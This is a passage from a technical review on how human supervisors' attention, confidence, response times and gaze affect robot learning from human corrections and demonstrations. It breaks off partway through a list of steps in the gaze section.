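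Attention fades much faster in some tasks. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes one in which people watch a stream of images and report any that stays on the screen for 1.12 seconds instead of the usual 0.8. Detection drops within three minutes.

These curves are group averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals seldom follow them closely. A learning system therefore can't infer how attentive its supervisor is just from how long they have been watching.

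### Seeing less well or responding less readily

Someone who misses more signals after an hour may have become worse at telling signals from other events, or may want more evidence before responding. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each event gives the observer an amount of evidence that varies randomly, following a bell curve. Signals give more evidence on average than other events, but the curves for the two kinds of event overlap.

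Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the amount of evidence at which the observer responds, measured from the midpoint between the averages. A high criterion means a reluctant observer. With Φ(z) again the share of the bell curve below z,

- share of signals detected = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- share of other events that cause a false alarm = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

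Suppose one supervisor of the robot arm has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 1, and another has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 0.5. Both catch half of the robot's errors, since d′/2 − c is zero for both, but the first interrupts about 2% of the good actions and the second about 16%. The table adds a third case and shows how many takeovers are justified if one action in five is bad.

| Sensitivity | Criterion | Errors caught | Good actions interrupted | Takeovers that are justified |
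|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 2% | 85% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 44% |
| 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 57% |

Bad actions make up 11% of those the first supervisor lets pass and 13% of those the second lets pass. Letting an action pass therefore means nearly the same thing for both supervisors, but their takeovers differ much more. A program that penalises the policy for every takeover would punish good actions more often than bad ones under the second supervisor. In the lunar-lander tests by Pronovost and colleagues, needless stops did far more damage than missed stops.

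The two supervisors also need different help. The first could catch 84% of errors just by acting on weaker evidence, as the table's last row shows, but would then raise as many false alarms as the second. If the second supervisor did the same, false alarms would rise well above 16%, so that supervisor needs a clearer view of the robot or more practice.

### Sixty years of dispute

Researchers began to apply this theory to vigilance in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers become more reluctant to respond the longer they watch, but Jane Mackworth and Taylor, who asked people to spot brief pauses in a moving clock hand, concluded that sensitivity falls. Klein and Feltmate point out that Broadbent and Gregory's observers did not detect fewer signals over time, so there was no decline to explain.

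By the end of the 1970s, Parasuraman had sorted the published experiments by type of task and found that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. Watching a robot arm for a slight departure from its usual path may well be a task of this kind. But in 1995, See and colleagues combined results from 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, across many types of task.

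Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of this loss is an illusion. In an easy task, people make almost no false alarms. If they become more reluctant to report a target, detections fall but false alarms can't fall any further, so calculated sensitivity drops. They tested this by having people look for names of four-legged creatures in a series of words. For one group, they included equally rare decoys, the names of other creatures, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When they compared only targets and decoys, the criterion had risen and sensitivity had not changed. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur, but think it goes too far to reject a loss of sensitivity in all vigilance tasks.

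Both sides can also mistake inattention for a change in judgement. If an observer with a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0 looks away 40% of the time, detections fall from 84% to 50% and false alarms from 16% to under 10%. The formulas then give a sensitivity of 1.3 and a criterion of 0.65, although neither has changed while the observer is looking.

The lapse rate in the takeover formula accounts for this, and vigilance researchers have begun to fit curves that include one. The first such study found that sensitivity fell while reluctance and lapses increased. According to Hemmerich and colleagues, later studies using the same approach found reliable evidence only for the increases in reluctance and lapses. Reanalysis of a large dataset that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity found lapses instead. A realistic model of a supervisor therefore probably needs a lapse rate and a tolerance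 that both rise during a session, but most of the simulated teachers in the previous section had constant faults.

### When errors become rare

People who supervise a robot mostly watch it work correctly. *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* (Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich, 2021) compared monitoring in which problems are rare with monitoring in which they are frequent. Participants watched dots move along visible paths towards an object in the middle of a screen. Each dot was supposed to turn away before reaching the object. If a dot of the relevant colour failed to turn, the participant had to press a button before it hit the object. In one condition 50% of the dots of that colour failed to turn, and in the other 6% did. Participants spent about half an hour on each condition.

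At the start, participants missed 29% of the frequent targets and 40% of the rare ones. Over the next few blocks of trials, misses of frequent targets fell to about 17% and stayed there. Misses of rare targets kept rising, to as much as 76% in the last block, and participants became slower to respond to the ones they caught. General tiredness doesn't explain why the same people got better at one version of the task and worse at the other.

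Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues warn against relying on the figure for any single block, because each 110-second block contained only two rare targets and 16 frequent ones. The upward trend over the whole session is better evidence than the 76%. They also recorded magnetic signals from the participants' brains and could use these signals to predict misses more than a second in advance.

People also miss rare targets more often in still pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts a classic result by Wolfe and colleagues: misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of pictures with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs in radiologists and airport security staff, so training does not remove it.

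As a policy learns from its supervisor, it makes fewer errors, which moves the supervisor from the first condition towards the second. Suppose a policy improves from 16 bad actions in 32 to two, and assume the two final miss rates hold. The supervisor then misses 2.7 errors before the improvement and 1.5 after. If there are no false alarms, the share of bad actions among those the supervisor lets pass falls from 15% to 5%. It would have fallen to 1% if the supervisor had stayed as alert as before. The supervisor's silence becomes more trustworthy as the policy improves, but by much less than a program with a fixed model of the teacher would calculate.

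#### Caution or a wandering mind

The usual explanation for these misses is a higher criterion, meaning that people need more evidence before they call something a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading version with a second threshold, for how long people search before giving up. In this version, people who rarely see a target come to expect none, and the evidence threshold rises.

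Feedback can strengthen this expectation. In one study of road hazards, people missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rare, but only if they were told after each trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept confirming that there had been nothing to report. Supervisors may likewise come to expect no errors when a robot keeps working after each step at which they don't intervene. Feedback that emphasizes misses has the opposite effect. When researchers exaggerated how many cancers people had missed in a mammogram task, those people became too ready to report cancer. Showing supervisors the robot errors they failed to stop might therefore keep them from becoming too tolerant.

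Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer the rival explanation that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. The measure depends on people noticing and admitting that their minds had wandered. However, participants got no feedback on accuracy, so they could not use mind wandering to excuse a mistake they had just heard about.

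The difference matters to a learner because a higher criterion acts like greater tolerance, while a wandering mind acts like a higher lapse rate.

### Trust in a machine that has worked so far

A supervisor may also stop checking a system because it has given no trouble. Researchers call this automation-induced complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) defines it as monitoring an automated system too rarely, which leads to failures. The paper cites evidence that people who trust a system more tend to monitor it less well.

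Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while a program monitored four gauges and corrected faults. The experimenters warned them that the program would miss some faults, which they would have to spot and correct themselves. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes.

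For half of the participants, the program's reliability never changed. In every ten minutes, it caught 14 of the 16 faults for some of them and nine for the others. For the other half, the program alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. This second group soon caught more than 80% of the faults the program missed, while detection in the constant group stayed low. Surprisingly, detection within the constant group did not differ significantly between the two levels of reliability. Constant reliability seems to have encouraged complacency even when the program missed seven of the 16 faults. When the experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

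The effect appeared only when people had a second task. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found that the difference between constant and variable reliability emerged after about 20 minutes. But when people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently whether reliability varied or not. Complacency may therefore be partly a sensible way to divide attention, with people looking less often at whatever seems to need it least. It also need not involve daydreaming. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) measured mind wandering in 16 people who supervised an automated system and found that it did not depend on the system's reliability.

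It is hard to say which of Parasuraman's groups a robot's supervisor resembles. The policy changes at each retraining, which could keep the supervisor alert, as changing reliability did in the experiment. But the policy stays the same between retrainings, and over a whole project it mostly improves, whereas the program in the experiment repeatedly got better and then worse.

### The time needed to resume control

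A supervisor who has noticed a problem still needs time to act. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control from an automated car. They measured the time from a warning or a visible hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The mean was 2.72 seconds, long enough for a robot that receives 20 commands a second to receive about 54. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest was in an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

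The table shows average differences between pairs of conditions within the same studies.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the danger | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| A takeover warning, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover in the experiment | −1.00 s |

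The figure for closed eyes is based on five studies at most. The evidence for the effect of a held device is stronger, and at 20 commands a second that effect would add about 27 commands to the delay. Tasks that occupied only the eyes added much less delay, so much of the delay may come from putting the device down and returning the hands to the controls.

Drivers who had more time took over more slowly, so their takeover times partly reflect choice. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. Similarly, robot designers who time a supervisor's reactions in an emergency drill will probably underestimate how long the supervisor takes to react to a slow drift that doesn't look urgent. The supervisor's first takeover of the day may also be slower than the next.

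Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and stress that takeover times have a long tail, so an appreciable share of drivers need much longer than the mean. They doubt that any fixed allowance, such as the common seven seconds, suits every driver and situation, and propose that the car instead predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer. Expert Intervention Learning could similarly lengthen its window of bad steps when the supervisor is likely to be slow.

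The exact figures may not carry over to real vehicles, let alone robots. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Four vehicle manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers, for which Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But drivers in most of the experiments got an audible or visual warning. In human-gated learning, nobody warns the supervisor, who first has to notice that something is wrong.

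### Fatigue, boredom and motivation

Sleep loss has one of the best-measured effects on attention. In the psychomotor vigilance task, people press a key as soon as a timer starts, and researchers usually count a response slower than half a second as a lapse. Klein and Feltmate report that partial or total sleep loss has moderate to large effects, even in three-minute tests. In the extreme case, drivers fall asleep at the wheel. But Liang and colleagues note that long periods of passive watching can fatigue people without making them drowsy.

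Theorists disagree about why attention fades in well-rested people. Overload theories hold that watching for rare events is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. In support, several experiments found steeper declines in more demanding tasks, and lack of sleep makes the decline worse. Underload theories hold that the work is too dull to keep people's attention. In support, people report more stray thoughts as a task goes on, and some do better when it becomes more varied or engaging.

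The theories have opposite implications for a designer, who should give the supervisor less work under one and more under the other. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined under both low and high mental load but not under moderate load, although later studies have not always reproduced this. Parasuraman's experiments suggest that the simplest remedy for boredom, giving the supervisor something else to do, is risky. If boredom is why attention fades, involving the supervisor more in the robot's task would be safer than adding an unrelated job.

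Other theories explain the decline in terms of motivation. On the opportunity-cost account, people keep comparing the value of watching with that of other things they could do or think about, and gradually shift their effort to those things. On the resource-control account, people's mental resources stay constant, but they lose control over how those resources are used, so more and more go to stray thoughts. If these theories are right, higher stakes should help, and they do to some extent. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards during a watch improve performance, but only briefly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), extra reward for rare targets helped people find them, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

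Klein and Feltmate doubt that a single explanation will cover all the findings, and think that several causes usually operate at once. So a learning system's supervisor who goes silent late in a session could be exhausted or bored, or could have reasonably decided to attend to something else, and the remedy for one cause may make another worse.

### From watching a clock to teaching a robot

Some researchers question whether the vigilance decrement applies much outside the laboratory. Hancock argues that it arises largely because experimenters force people to keep watching something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that studies of automated driving and military surveillance have found similar declines. They also cite a study of mammogram reading, a high-stakes task, that found no loss of sensitivity over time.

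The tasks differ from robot supervision in other ways. Many last less than an hour. Participants also know in advance exactly what counts as a signal, whereas a robot's supervisor has to judge whether an odd movement is an error.

The observers in these experiments were also not training anything. The experimenters set how often the pointer jumped and the dots missed their turns, and watching well did not change it. A robot's supervisor can see the policy improve after a correction. This gives the supervisor feedback and a reason to care, both of which might slow the decline in attention. But the improvement also makes errors rarer and the robot easier to trust, which in the laboratory made people miss more.

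## Experiments on stated confidence and response time

The vigilance experiments measured only whether people noticed a signal. To judge how far to trust each correction, a learning system could ask the supervisor how sure they are of it. It could also record how long the supervisor takes to answer a question, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

### How well people know when they are right

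People are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that 80% of the answers they call "80% sure" are correct. Telling their right answers from their wrong ones is a separate skill. Suppose two supervisors each make 100 corrections, of which 80 are right. The first says "80% sure" every time and is perfectly calibrated, but these ratings don't help the program identify the 20 wrong corrections. The second says 99% for every right correction and 90% for every wrong one. This supervisor is overconfident by 17 points on average, yet the program could remove all the wrong corrections by ignoring any rated below 95%.

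Psychologists use the term metacognitive bias for a general tendency to report high or low confidence, and metacognitive sensitivity for how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. A program can correct a steady bias by using some test questions whose answers it knows, but it can't correct poor sensitivity, because the reports lack the information needed to tell which answers are right.

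People's confidence is somewhat sensitive to whether they are right. In *Metacognitive bias resulting from trade-off between local and global motion signals*, participants judged moving patterns and were clearly more confident when they were right. But bias shifts with circumstances. In *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, people who saw more variable evidence became less confident than their accuracy justified, whether their answers were right or wrong.

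Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. If someone always says "80% sure" but gets 60% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones right, they are overconfident by 20 points on the hard ones and underconfident by 15 on the easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. It arises whenever confidence varies less than accuracy does. For a robot's supervisor, the hard questions are likely to be the unfamiliar situations where the policy most needs correct answers.

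Overconfidence also depends on the form of the question. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, cite evidence that people show little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they have to give a numerical range. A supervisor's confidence that a robot arm should have gone left rather than right is therefore probably more trustworthy than their 90% confidence that a range of steering angles contains the right one.

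### What practice and feedback change

*Knowing What You Know* (2026) treats the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who perform badly are highly confident, as a failure of calibration. If teachers show this effect, a learner that gives more weight to confident teachers would give more weight to some of the worst ones.

Practice doesn't necessarily make confidence more informative. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, people became more accurate and more confident as they practised a visual task, but their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones did not change significantly. An experienced supervisor may make fewer mistakes without getting better at flagging the ones that remain.

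The evidence on feedback is mixed. Participants in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* underestimated themselves less after the task than before it. Their average bias score went from −14.5 to −6.3, where zero means no bias. But the bias also shrank significantly in the group that got no feedback, so experience of the task must account for part of the change.

Feedback can also mislead people about their own performance. In *Distorted learning from local metacognition supports transdiagnostic underconfidence*, mostly positive feedback sharply raised people's estimates of their performance and mostly negative feedback sharply lowered them, while their accuracy stayed the same. A robot that usually succeeds after a correction might similarly raise its supervisor's estimate of their own performance, even if it would have succeeded without the correction.

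Some biases in confidence persist despite feedback. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* reports that people are less confident when their decisions affect others, although they are just as accurate. The researchers told 108 participants after every decision whether it had been right, and summarised their accuracy after every ten. Participants were more confident than people who had no feedback, but they were still less confident when deciding for others. A program that learned how a supervisor's confidence relates to their accuracy while they practised alone might therefore mistake lower confidence for lower accuracy once the robot was working near other people.

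### Training on people's doubts

Pavlovic and colleagues tested whether a learner benefits from knowing what people are unsure about. They asked 480 people to look at images of digits and say "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. If "unsure" counts half as much as "yes", someone who answers "yes" for 4 and "unsure" for 9 gives a label that is two thirds 4 and one third 9. The learner trains on the average of about six people's labels for each image.

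Asking several people also corrects wrong labels, which could improve accuracy even if the labels didn't record doubt. To separate the two effects, Pavlovic and colleagues trained other networks on the majority answer alone. On handwritten digits that the annotators disagreed about, one type of network reached 69.8% accuracy with majority labels and 73.7% with averaged labels. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 74.7%, when "unsure" had the same weight as "yes", so the gain came from keeping the alternatives that people considered rather than from giving less weight to the doubtful ones.

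The researchers thought the main benefit was better calibration on difficult images and more consistent training. Calibration here meant that the network's probabilities resembled the annotators', so the result doesn't show that the annotators' doubts were justified. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed one of three attention checks, so they didn't test how useful an inattentive person's "unsure" would be.

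Stated confidence may be most useful when many labels are wrong. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews work by Calma and colleagues, who attached each annotator's own confidence to every label and found that this helped more as the number of wrong labels increased.

### Quality scores for demonstrations

Wu and colleagues brought a related idea to imitation learning in 2019. They attributed imperfect demonstrations to distractions and people's limited attention. They also argued that judging a performance is easier than giving one, as Luo and colleagues later argued about takeovers.

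Their quality score r is the probability that a step, meaning a state together with the action taken there, came from an optimal demonstrator and not from a worse one. Let p(x) be the frequency of step x in all the demonstrations, and α the share of steps that came from the optimal demonstrator. By Bayes' rule,

frequency of x in the optimal demonstrations = p(x) × r(x) / α.

Weighting each step by r/α therefore makes the mixed data resemble data from the optimal demonstrator alone. If α is one third, roughly its value in the experiments, a step with a score of 0.9 has a weight of 2.7 and one with a score of 0.1 has a weight of 0.3.

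Only 20% of the steps had scores. The first of the two methods, 2IWIL (two-step importance weighting imitation learning), trains a classifier to predict the rest. Let ℓ₊ be the classifier's penalty on a step if the step is optimal, and ℓ₋ its penalty if the step is not. The expected penalty is

r ℓ₊ + (1 − r) ℓ₋ = r (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋) + ℓ₋.

The last term contains no score, so the program can average it over the unscored steps too. It needs the scored fifth of the steps only for the first term. Once all the scores are filled in, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's steps from the weighted demonstrations, and the policy trains until the two are hard to tell apart.

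The other method, IC-GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning with imperfect demonstration and confidence), trains the policy without predicting the missing scores. It estimates the bad steps by weighting the scored steps by 1 − r, mixes this estimate with the policy's steps, and trains the policy until the mixture resembles the full set of demonstrations. Since the mixture and the demonstrations contain the same bad steps, the policy has to match the good ones. IC-GAIL learned more slowly than 2IWIL but generally ended with better policies, perhaps because no errors carried over from a separate prediction stage.

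In simulated movement tasks, both methods did much better than imitation that ignored the scores. However, the demonstrations came from three policies, one fully trained and two from earlier in training, rather than from people. The scores came from a classifier trained on those demonstrations, also without human input.

Wu and colleagues also added random noise to the scores in one task. It did little harm, which they took as a sign that the methods could cope with human error. Unlike a person's bias, however, independent noise tends to average out over many steps. A scorer who halved every score would change nothing for the scored steps, because the program divides by the average score. But a scorer who added 0.2 to every score would turn 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.9 and 0.3, so the better step would count three times as much as the worse one instead of seven times.

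### Inferring the scores from rankings

*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* notes this bias, since a careful demonstrator may give the same demonstration a lower score than an optimistic one would. In its method, people only rank a few demonstrations from best to worst. Someone who would score every demonstration too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

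The program starts with a weight for every step and repeats three operations:

1. Make a trial update of the imitation learner with the current weights.
2. Work out how each weight affected the learner's ability to reproduce the known ranking, and adjust the weights to reduce its ranking errors.
3. Discard the trial update and make a real one with the new weights.

The ranking test is possible because this type of imitation learner also infers a reward function. If the inferred reward ranks a demonstration with a collision above one without, the program lowers the weights of the steps that led to that ranking.

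The paper proves that the ranking error never increases if the updates that improve imitation also tend to improve the ranking. The weights approach the best possible ones only if the ranking error is also a convex function of the weights, a condition few neural networks are likely to meet.

With rankings for only 5% of the demonstrations, the method had the highest average return in all four main tests. The difference from the next-best method was statistically significant for a simulated reaching arm (p = 0.000005) and a real arm that moved a bottle past an obstacle (p = 0.02), but not for a four-legged robot (p = 0.14) or a simulated version of the bottle task (p = 0.10). When the researchers removed all the optimal demonstrations for the four-legged robot, the method again came first, and the difference was significant.

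The comparison put 2IWIL and IC-GAIL at a disadvantage because they need confidence scores, and the researchers gave them evenly spaced scores based on the ranking. These scores were probably inaccurate. The demonstrations came from partly trained policies or were hand-crafted to range from near-optimal to failed. The tests therefore show that a program can identify which demonstrations to trust, but not whether it can find a careless moment in one person's otherwise good demonstration.

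### Why hard choices take longer

Response time needs no extra effort from the teacher. To use it, a program needs a model that connects time with preference, and the usual one is the drift-diffusion model. It assumes that a person who compares two options accumulates evidence until there is enough to decide. After time τ, the evidence is

E(τ) = vτ + B(τ),

where the drift v is the difference in value between the options and B is random noise that averages zero. The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches +a and the second if it reaches −a. A higher barrier a describes a more cautious person, who decides more slowly but makes fewer mistakes. The full response time also includes a period for taking in the question and pressing the button.

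The model gives exact formulas for choices and times:

- P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))
- mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av), or a² if v is zero

The first is the Boltzmann rule with a rationality coefficient of 2a. In the table, the barrier and the noise strength are both 1.

| Drift | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
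| 6 | over 99.99% | 0.17 |

Someone with a drift of 3 and someone with a drift of 6 will probably both choose the same option 100 times in a row, but the one with a drift of 6 decides in half the time.

Response times can also distinguish caution from strength of preference. A person with a barrier of 2 and a drift of 0.5 picks the better option 88% of the time, as does a person with a barrier of 1 and a drift of 1. But the first person, who is more cautious, takes 3.05 units of time on average, four times as long as the second. This comparison assumes that both people's evidence is equally noisy.

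### Dividing choices by times

A simple estimator follows from looking at the evidence at the moment of decision in two ways. Code the choice c as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. The evidence then equals a × c, because it has just reached one of the barriers. It also equals the drift times the decision time, plus noise that averages zero. Averaging over many decisions gives

a × mean choice = v × mean time, so v / a = mean choice / mean time.

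If the supervisor picks the first path in all of 100 comparisons and takes 0.33 units of time on average, the estimated preference strength is 1 / 0.33, or about 3. An estimate from choices alone would be infinite, because 100 identical answers set no upper limit on the strength of the preference.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this ratio to learn preferences over many options at once. Each option has a list of features, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The program computes the ratio for every question and fits the weights by linear regression. It learns the weights only up to the unknown factor a, which is enough to rank the options.

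They proved that the estimates approach the true values as answers accumulate, and that response times help most when preferences are strong. The information in a choice depends on its variance, which falls from 0.42 at a drift of 1 to 0.01 at a drift of 3. The corresponding quantity for the combined estimator is the mean decision time, which falls only from 0.76 to 0.33. For a single question with a drift of 3, the large-sample theorem bounds the typical error after 100 answers at about 0.17. The finite-sample guarantee is far looser, requiring about 930 answers to ensure an error of less than 1 with 95% probability.

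A program that uses only choices could instead ask about options that are nearly tied, where choices vary more. But it would have to know in advance which options those are, and people take longest to answer these questions.

Li and colleagues tested the estimator with three datasets of people's choices and response times. In one, 42 people chose between pairs of gambles over food, and in another, 31 people compared 17 snacks with a reference snack. The program had a fixed amount of each person's time to find their favourite option, and it made fewer mistakes when it used response times. Counting the time people spent taking in the question as part of the response time made little difference.

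However, these tests used simulated answers rather than the recorded ones. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's data, then used it to generate new choices and response times. The human data made the simulated people realistic in speed, caution and tastes, but they all followed the model exactly.

### One answer per question, from many people

Datasets for training image and language models often contain only one answer to each question, so there is no average time to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, have a program predict the mean time t for each question. An error in this prediction could distort the learned preferences, so they designed a loss that limits the damage:

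(c − (T − t) r₀ − r t)².

Here c is the choice, T is the recorded time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the difference in value, and r is the estimate being trained. When r₀ and r agree, t cancels out and leaves (c − T r)², so small errors in t have almost no effect near the right answer.

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues proved that a choice-only learner's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their learner's error grows only polynomially. Their learner was also more accurate in every experiment. However, all the response times were simulated, even in a test with about 500,000 images from a real dataset. In that test, a scoring model supplied the difference in value between two images, and a drift-diffusion model then generated both the choice and the response time.

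The method assumes that everyone has the same preferences. Suppose instead that 70% of people mildly prefer option A, with a drift of 1, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 4. A gets 62% of the choices, although the average preference favours B by 0.5. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time still gives the wrong answer, favouring A by 0.38.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, weighted each answer by a function of its response time, so that very quick answers count for much more. They proved that the result approaches the true average preference even if each anonymous person answers only once, provided that everyone has the same barrier. They tested the method on synthetic data and on a dataset of people choosing between sooner and later rewards. The error of the choice-only method stopped shrinking, while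 their method did as well as a version that knew the barrier in advance. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that choices alone are not always enough to adapt to people the model has not seen before, but choices with response times are.

### A distracted person is slow too

The drift-diffusion model treats all the time before an answer as time spent weighing the options, except for a short period for taking in the question and responding. Suppose a supervisor with a drift of 3 gives 100 answers, and incoming messages delay five of them by 5 units each. The mean time rises from 0.33 to 0.58, and the estimated preference drops from 3 to 1.7, although the answers are the same. Inattention can also make people answer faster, so someone who clicks at random without looking at the options appears to have a strong preference.

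Li and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where people's focus varies. Before fitting their models, they removed snack trials that were shorter than 0.2 seconds or more than five standard deviations longer than the mean, which would have excluded the most obvious lapses.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times, and only within groups of comparable answers, such as those from one annotator or one session. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, on the assumption that faster answers reflect stronger preferences. It then adds an imaginary comparison of strength zero at the bottom.

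Let s be the learned difference in value between the chosen and the rejected option. The probability of a ranking is a product with one factor for each place, and each factor is

exp(s of the comparison in this place) / sum of exp(s) over all comparisons not yet placed.

Suppose an annotator answers one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, and the learned strengths are 1.7 and 0.5. The observed ranking puts the faster answer first, the slower one second and zero last, and its probability is 0.67 × 0.62, or 42%. If the strengths were swapped, the probability would be 17%. Training raises the probability of the observed rankings, so it pushes the faster answer towards the larger strength. Ranking both answers above zero keeps the learned preference pointing towards the option the person chose. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann rule, so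 answers without a recorded time can be part of the same training data.

Grouping by annotator prevents a slow person from appearing indifferent to everything. Grouping by session could do the same for someone who slows down as they tire, because the program would compare answers from the third hour only with each other. Ranking also limits the effect of a single long interruption, since an answer can't fall lower than last in its group. But a ten-minute pause still puts the answer last, so the method handles stable differences in speed between people or sessions much better than moments of distraction within a session.

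#### Tests with generated and recorded times

Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on synthetic choices with generated response times. They divided the data into five groups and multiplied the times in each by a random factor to imitate fast and slow annotators. ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data as a learner that used only choices to reach the same performance. Performance dropped when they shuffled the times, so the times contributed information. A method that estimated preference strength directly from each response time, without adjusting for the differences in speed, did worse than ignoring time.

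They then used recorded human times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models, with four people judging each pair. Response times did not help on this dataset. The researchers suggest this may be because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference and justify it, which added to the recorded time. Response times could still help in simpler tasks, but this result is a reason not to rely on the results with generated times.

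Annotators in MultiPref also marked each preference as "slight" or "clear", which describes how much better one answer is, not exactly how sure the person feels. Ranking each annotator's comparisons by these marks raised the score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points, and matched the choice-only learner with about 30% fewer comparisons. Agreement was the most useful of the three signals, but it isn't available to a robot with one supervisor.

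The last tests, on three simulated moving robots and a motorway-merging task, took the strength of each preference from the simulator's own reward, without using people or response times. The resulting policies were generally better, but often by less than the margin of error.

Response times are harder to interpret for takeovers than for comparisons, because a program can record when it presented a question but not when the supervisor first saw that the arm was sliding. For comparisons, Li and colleagues propose using eye tracking to monitor attention and discard unreliable response times.

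## Studies of gaze and of one person supervising several robots

An eye tracker films a person's eyes and calculates where on a screen or in a room they are looking. In robot learning, a demonstrator's gaze can show which objects matter, so that the policy learns to rely on those parts of the image. While a policy runs, the supervisor's gaze can show whether they were watching when the robot made an error, which affects how strongly a lack of intervention suggests approval.

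### What the demonstrator looks at

In an early study, *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning* (Saran, Thomaz and colleagues, 2019), 20 people wore eye-tracking glasses while they taught a robot to pour pasta and place a ladle. They either did the task with their own hands in front of the robot's camera or moved the robot's arm through it. With both methods, they spent much more time looking at objects that mattered for the task than at anything else.

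In one gaze study, people demonstrated placing a ladle in the gap between a bowl and a plate. One instruction was to put it to the right of the bowl, and the other was to put it to the left of the plate. Both led to the same spot, so the movement alone couldn't show which rule the robot should learn, although the rules would give different positions if the plate were moved. On average, people looked longer at the object named in the instruction.

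Saran and colleagues used these looking times to choose between reward functions that explained the ladle's position equally well. They treated a reward function as less probable if it gave more weight to the plate when the person had looked longer at the bowl, or the reverse. They tested the result on 100 simulated table layouts. Using gaze from five demonstrations by hand reduced the loss from misplacing the ladle by 93% for the bowl instruction and by 42% for the plate instruction. When people had moved the robot's arm instead, the average improvement was 54% rather than 67%, probably because they kept glancing at its gripper.

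#### Turning gaze into a training target

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* lists three common ways to use gaze: giving it to the policy as an extra input, using it to mask out the parts of the image that people ignore, and adding a second training objective based on it. The first two change the policy's input, so the policy needs measured or predicted gaze even when it works alone, while the third affects only training.

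*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took this last approach. Twenty people remotely operated a robot through 40 tasks, producing 12,000 demonstrations, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the robot's camera feed. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Such a model divides each image into patches and gives more attention to the patches it treats as more relevant to the instruction.

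The program turns gaze into a target for this attention in four steps:

1. Transfer the point the operator looked at to the other camera views, because the operator sees one view at a time but the policy uses all three.
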